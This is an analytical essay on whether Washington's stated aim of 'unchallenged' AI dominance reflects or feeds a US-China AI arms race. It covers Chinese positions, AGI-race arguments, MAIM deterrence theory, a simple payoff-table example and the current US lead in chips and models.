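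In September 2026, Victor Gao told a peace forum in Penang, Malaysia, that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He also accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI". Gao is vice-president of a think tank, the Center for China and Globalization, and was not announcing government policy, though *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, carried his remarks under a headline in which "China" warned the United States. He was responding to the idea of dominance and did not quote Trump's order, so his remarks are not evidence that Chinese officials have taken up the phrase.

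### China's own aim to lead

China also set itself the goal of leading in AI, well before Trump's order. In its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to bring Chinese AI theory, technology and applications to a world-leading level by 2030 and make the country the world's 主要 ("main" or "major") center of AI innovation. Translating 主要 as "primary" makes the goal sound more exclusive than it may be.

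Later writing is at least as confident. In July 2026, the state website China.com.cn published an article by Hao (2026) titled *中国正引领构建AI全球新秩序* ("China is leading the construction of a new global AI order"). Chen and Gu mentioned China's large patent holdings and its open model Kimi K3 in the same article as Xi's appeal to consensus. Even Cai and Wang, after criticizing American technological hegemony, recommended that China help lead the global governance agenda.

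Some Chinese commentators are franker about power. MERICS, a German research institute, quoted the internet entrepreneur Fang Xingdong as calling technology "the source of change in world hegemony". He used 霸权 (hegemony) as a neutral term for what rising powers win, but official writers do not use it that way. According to a summary in *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng wants China to use cheap, open models to gain commercial and geopolitical influence in third countries. His proposal is close to the White House's ecosystem theory.

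Still, the 2017 goal leaves room for other countries to be strong too. China's priorities may also differ. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities). The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* describes the government's "AI Plus" policy as a ten-year effort to spread AI through the economy and society by 2035.

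China's milder language is weak evidence of milder ambitions. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, which quotes the epigraph, suggests that the wording probably reflects both real conviction and diplomatic strategy. Beijing has good reason to talk about sharing while it tries to win over countries that worry about depending on American technology.

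## Whether the phrase describes or feeds an AI arms race

An arms race is a contest in which each side builds up military capability because the other does. It can grow out of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. In the textbook case, both states want only safety and each misreads the other. The aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance fits that case badly, because a rival that feels threatened by it may have understood it correctly.

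Three claims are easy to confuse here: that the United States and China are in a race, that Trump's words announce an American aim to win it, and that announcing the aim makes the race worse. They are separate claims because China could be racing regardless of what Washington says, and Washington could promise to win a race that no other country has entered.

The American aim is hardly in dispute, and officials have stated it for AI more directly than the epigraph does. In the July 2025 White House release announcing the plan, Sacks said that the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power, and Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". Politicians in both parties have expressed this aim. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat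 Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

### Whether there is a race

The answer depends on what counts as winning the race. For many American writers, it means reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that a state is racing if its main aim in frontier AI is to reach AGI before others. The winner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control over everyone else.

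They argued that no race was under way in mid-2025 by that definition. Governments were spending little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models openly. More than a year later, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still saw none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They also doubted that the United States was racing consistently, since it kept loosening its chip controls.

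Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Beijing's "AI Plus" policy does not mention AGI and that the government has not pooled computing power for a national project. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that does want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have also said they want AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring "development paths" towards it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cautions that Beijing deliberates in private, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public messages and rule changes.

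The two academic papers and the Transformer article are closer to one body of work than to three separate findings. Two people worked on both papers, and both papers rely on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who found no good evidence that China was pursuing an AGI race. He also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article. The public evidence still favors their case.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the real AGI race as one between companies, most of them American. Some of those companies have gained from describing it as a race between countries. According to Transformer, OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every policy the company wanted. Because companies can benefit from warnings about a race between countries, those warnings need careful checking, though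 they may still be true.

If the race is for market share, the United States and China are plainly in one. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compared the two countries' plans of July 2025 and found that they converge in practice despite their opposite rhetoric. Both governments want faster AI adoption at home, support exports and open models, and aim to manage risks without holding back development. Just Security also judged that neither government wants strong safety rules that the other might ignore, which is how competitors behave in a race, even one for customers.

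"Arms race" best fits the military part of the American plan, though most of the plan is about other things. If the plan's comparisons with rival security agencies lead Washington to speed up, it will be arming because its rivals are.

### The case for the wording

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to build AGI, argue that the case for it needs four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and some rival is racing or will. If all four hold, a country that comes second could be permanently subjugated. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024, when he wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

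Aschenbrenner also argued that a large lead would make AI safer, because the leader could use part of it to make sure its systems do what people intend. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the leader cares about safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for it. That is somewhat unfair to the plan, which Just Security found more detailed on frontier risks than China's. A harder problem for Aschenbrenner's argument is that a government that has announced it must never be challenged will find it difficult to decide that its lead is big enough to give some of it up for safety.

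Some administration officials don't accept the premise about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction", according to Transformer, and Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. On this view, which matches the plan's ecosystem theory, the United States would lose sales and influence over standards if China led. Those losses would be serious but recoverable, so they are a much stronger reason to try to lead than to seek "unchallenged" dominance.

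Supporters could also appeal to deterrence, since a rival convinced it can't win may not try. But in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known work on AI deterrence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rivals would respond to "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

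The argument is that the only state with superintelligence might be able to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrent. Its rivals could not trust a promise never to do so, so they would disrupt the project before it succeeded, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by striking data centers. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended the theory and said that states could treat the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. Critics had doubted that anyone could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that AI systems able to do AI research on their own could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that better algorithms and chips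 will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary, so sabotage can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

Alexandr Wang, one of the theory's three authors and then head of the data company Scale AI, had been among the most vocal advocates of winning the AI race. On the day after Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump signed the order containing the phrase two days later, though nothing suggests that the advertisement influenced it. About six weeks after that, Wang co-wrote a paper warning what a bid for dominance would provoke. The two positions are compatible if winning means staying ahead without trying to make the lead final, but "unquestioned and unchallenged" leaves little room for that distinction.

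Even so, MAIM gives no reason to expect that a phrase will cause an attack. In the theory, rivals sabotage a project they see as an imminent threat. Official talk of dominance could make them slightly more likely to see an ambiguous project that way.

### The case against it

Several writers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, objected to the plan's rhetoric in the week it came out, in reactions collected by Brookie, Herr and colleagues. Trey Herr asked what the United States was racing toward and found no answer in the plan. He compared it with the British and German race to build battleships before the First World War, in which industry encouraged the competition and shipbuilding moved away from what security required. Ananya Kumar and Nitansha Bansal added that there was "no common scoreboard" for deciding who had won.

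This objection is stronger than it may seem. A race to a decisive advantage has an end, but a race for market share, like one for economic growth, does not. A government that promises to keep its dominance unchallenged in such a contest has promised to compete indefinitely, and any Chinese success can then serve as an argument for more spending or less regulation.

Other critics objected to the plan's treatment of allies. Raul Brens wrote that the United States could lead, "but not through dominance alone", because alliances rest on trust and the plan offered partners a "buy American, trust American" model. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Kenton Thibaut wrote that the plan treats partners mostly as customers or obstacles, and Trisha Ray argued that an approach built on dominance undervalues what Washington has gained from setting the agenda in international bodies.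 Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) reached a similar view from London. It described an attempt to tie other countries into American systems, much as Microsoft Office once did, and doubted that large markets such as the European Union and India would accept this.

All of these were early predictions about the whole plan, driven more by concern about the export terms than by any slogan. They also support the claim that dominance will be hard to get, not that wanting it is dangerous. A country could lose allies by talking this way without prompting China to develop AI any faster.

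### Whether announcing the aim could start a race

The idea that talk of a race can itself do harm is older than the current rivalry. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) credits a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh with the point that the race narrative creates risks, as well as an actual race. Ó hÉigeartaigh later called the narrative a dangerous fiction that could bring about a real race. Rendall and colleagues agree that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold.

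An example with invented numbers shows when that could happen. Suppose Beijing must choose between restraint and racing without knowing what Washington will do. Higher numbers are better for Beijing.

| Beijing's choice | Washington restrains | Washington races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome here, perhaps because a country that races alone still risks an accident or sabotage. Let *p* be the probability Beijing assigns to Washington restraining itself. On average, restraint is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to Beijing, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above one half.

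Suppose that Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 60 percent. Restraint is then worth 2.8 to Beijing and racing 2.6, so it holds back. If an American declaration of dominance cuts its estimate to 40 percent, restraint is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so Beijing races. Washington may then conclude that it was right all along. But the declaration changes Beijing's choice only because its estimate was already close to 50 percent, where the two options are worth the same. A fall from 90 percent to 70, or from 30 to 10, would not change the choice.

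If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, because the winner really can dominate, the phrase no longer affects Beijing's choice. The expected payoff from racing is then 2 + 3*p*, which is always one more than from restraint, so Beijing races whatever it believes about Washington. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view of those who favor racing in these terms.

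Their revised numbers do not produce the more hopeful case. They lower the value of racing alone to 3, which is also what each state gets from mutual restraint. A state that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0, and two racers get 1 each. Racing is then no better than restraint if the rival is certain to restrain itself, but it is the better choice if there is any chance that the rival races. So they need a further premise, that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Their reasons for it include the effect of racing on what rivals think they must do, and they add that cooperation would bring benefits of its own.

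### What would settle it

A race would not show which set of payoffs is right, because mistrust alone can lead countries to race even if they fear only being left behind. A better test is how Beijing responds to an offer of restraint that it can verify. If it fears only being left behind, it should accept and keep to the deal, whereas if it expects to gain by racing alone, it should refuse or cheat. The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi agreed on in November 2026 are so far too vague to provide this test.

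Evidence about how much the winner would gain would also help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that followers can copy a leader's methods or steal its models, and that AI companies' security is not nearly strong enough to stop a determined state. The payoff from racing alone is unlikely to be as high as 5 if followers keep catching up within months, but that figure becomes more believable if AI that improves itself begins to widen the gap.

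To show that the words themselves had an effect, researchers would need to find that Beijing pooled computing power or closed its open models soon after American declarations, and not after American actions. This will be difficult because Washington imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, more than two years before Trump signed the order, and any Chinese government would pay more attention to those controls than to a sentence about a science council.

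The closest thing to direct evidence that the phrase feeds an arms race is an anecdote reported by Transformer. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance in AI, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is thin evidence, and the remark was about the plan's introduction, not the epigraph that contains the phrase. But it suggests that such language could do harm by weakening the people in the other country who favor caution.

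The phrase itself has probably done very little, since Chinese officials and state media don't seem to have taken it up. The broader official talk of dominance may have done some harm, though less than the chip controls.

### Whether "unchallenged" describes the present

The United States is well ahead in chips. Chatham House put the US share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about three-quarters in mid-2025. *Beyond the Benchmarks*, published in May 2026 by JPMorganChase's geopolitics center, still called hardware the clearest American advantage. It also described the American lead in capital as overwhelming, with US firms spending an estimated $490 billion on AI in 2025.

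JPMorganChase judged that the United States was ahead in frontier models, but by less than benchmark scores suggest. DeepSeek's V4, reportedly trained on Huawei's chips, was behind the best American systems but outperformed America's open models. Chinese open models were also gaining users around the world, which matters in a contest over whose technology other countries build on. The bank also saw China's advantage in energy growing.

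Overall, it concluded that the United States keeps a meaningful lead, but a narrower and more fragile one than most people assume. The ratings behind this conclusion are the bank's qualitative judgments, and they predate Washington's November rule on remote access to chips. Still, "unchallenged" was plainly wrong as a description of 2026. China also controls much of the supply of critical minerals, and JPMorganChase noted that American dependence on that supply had made Washington reluctant to retaliate against Beijing. "Dominance" fairly describes the American position in chips, although Huawei is a challenger even there.
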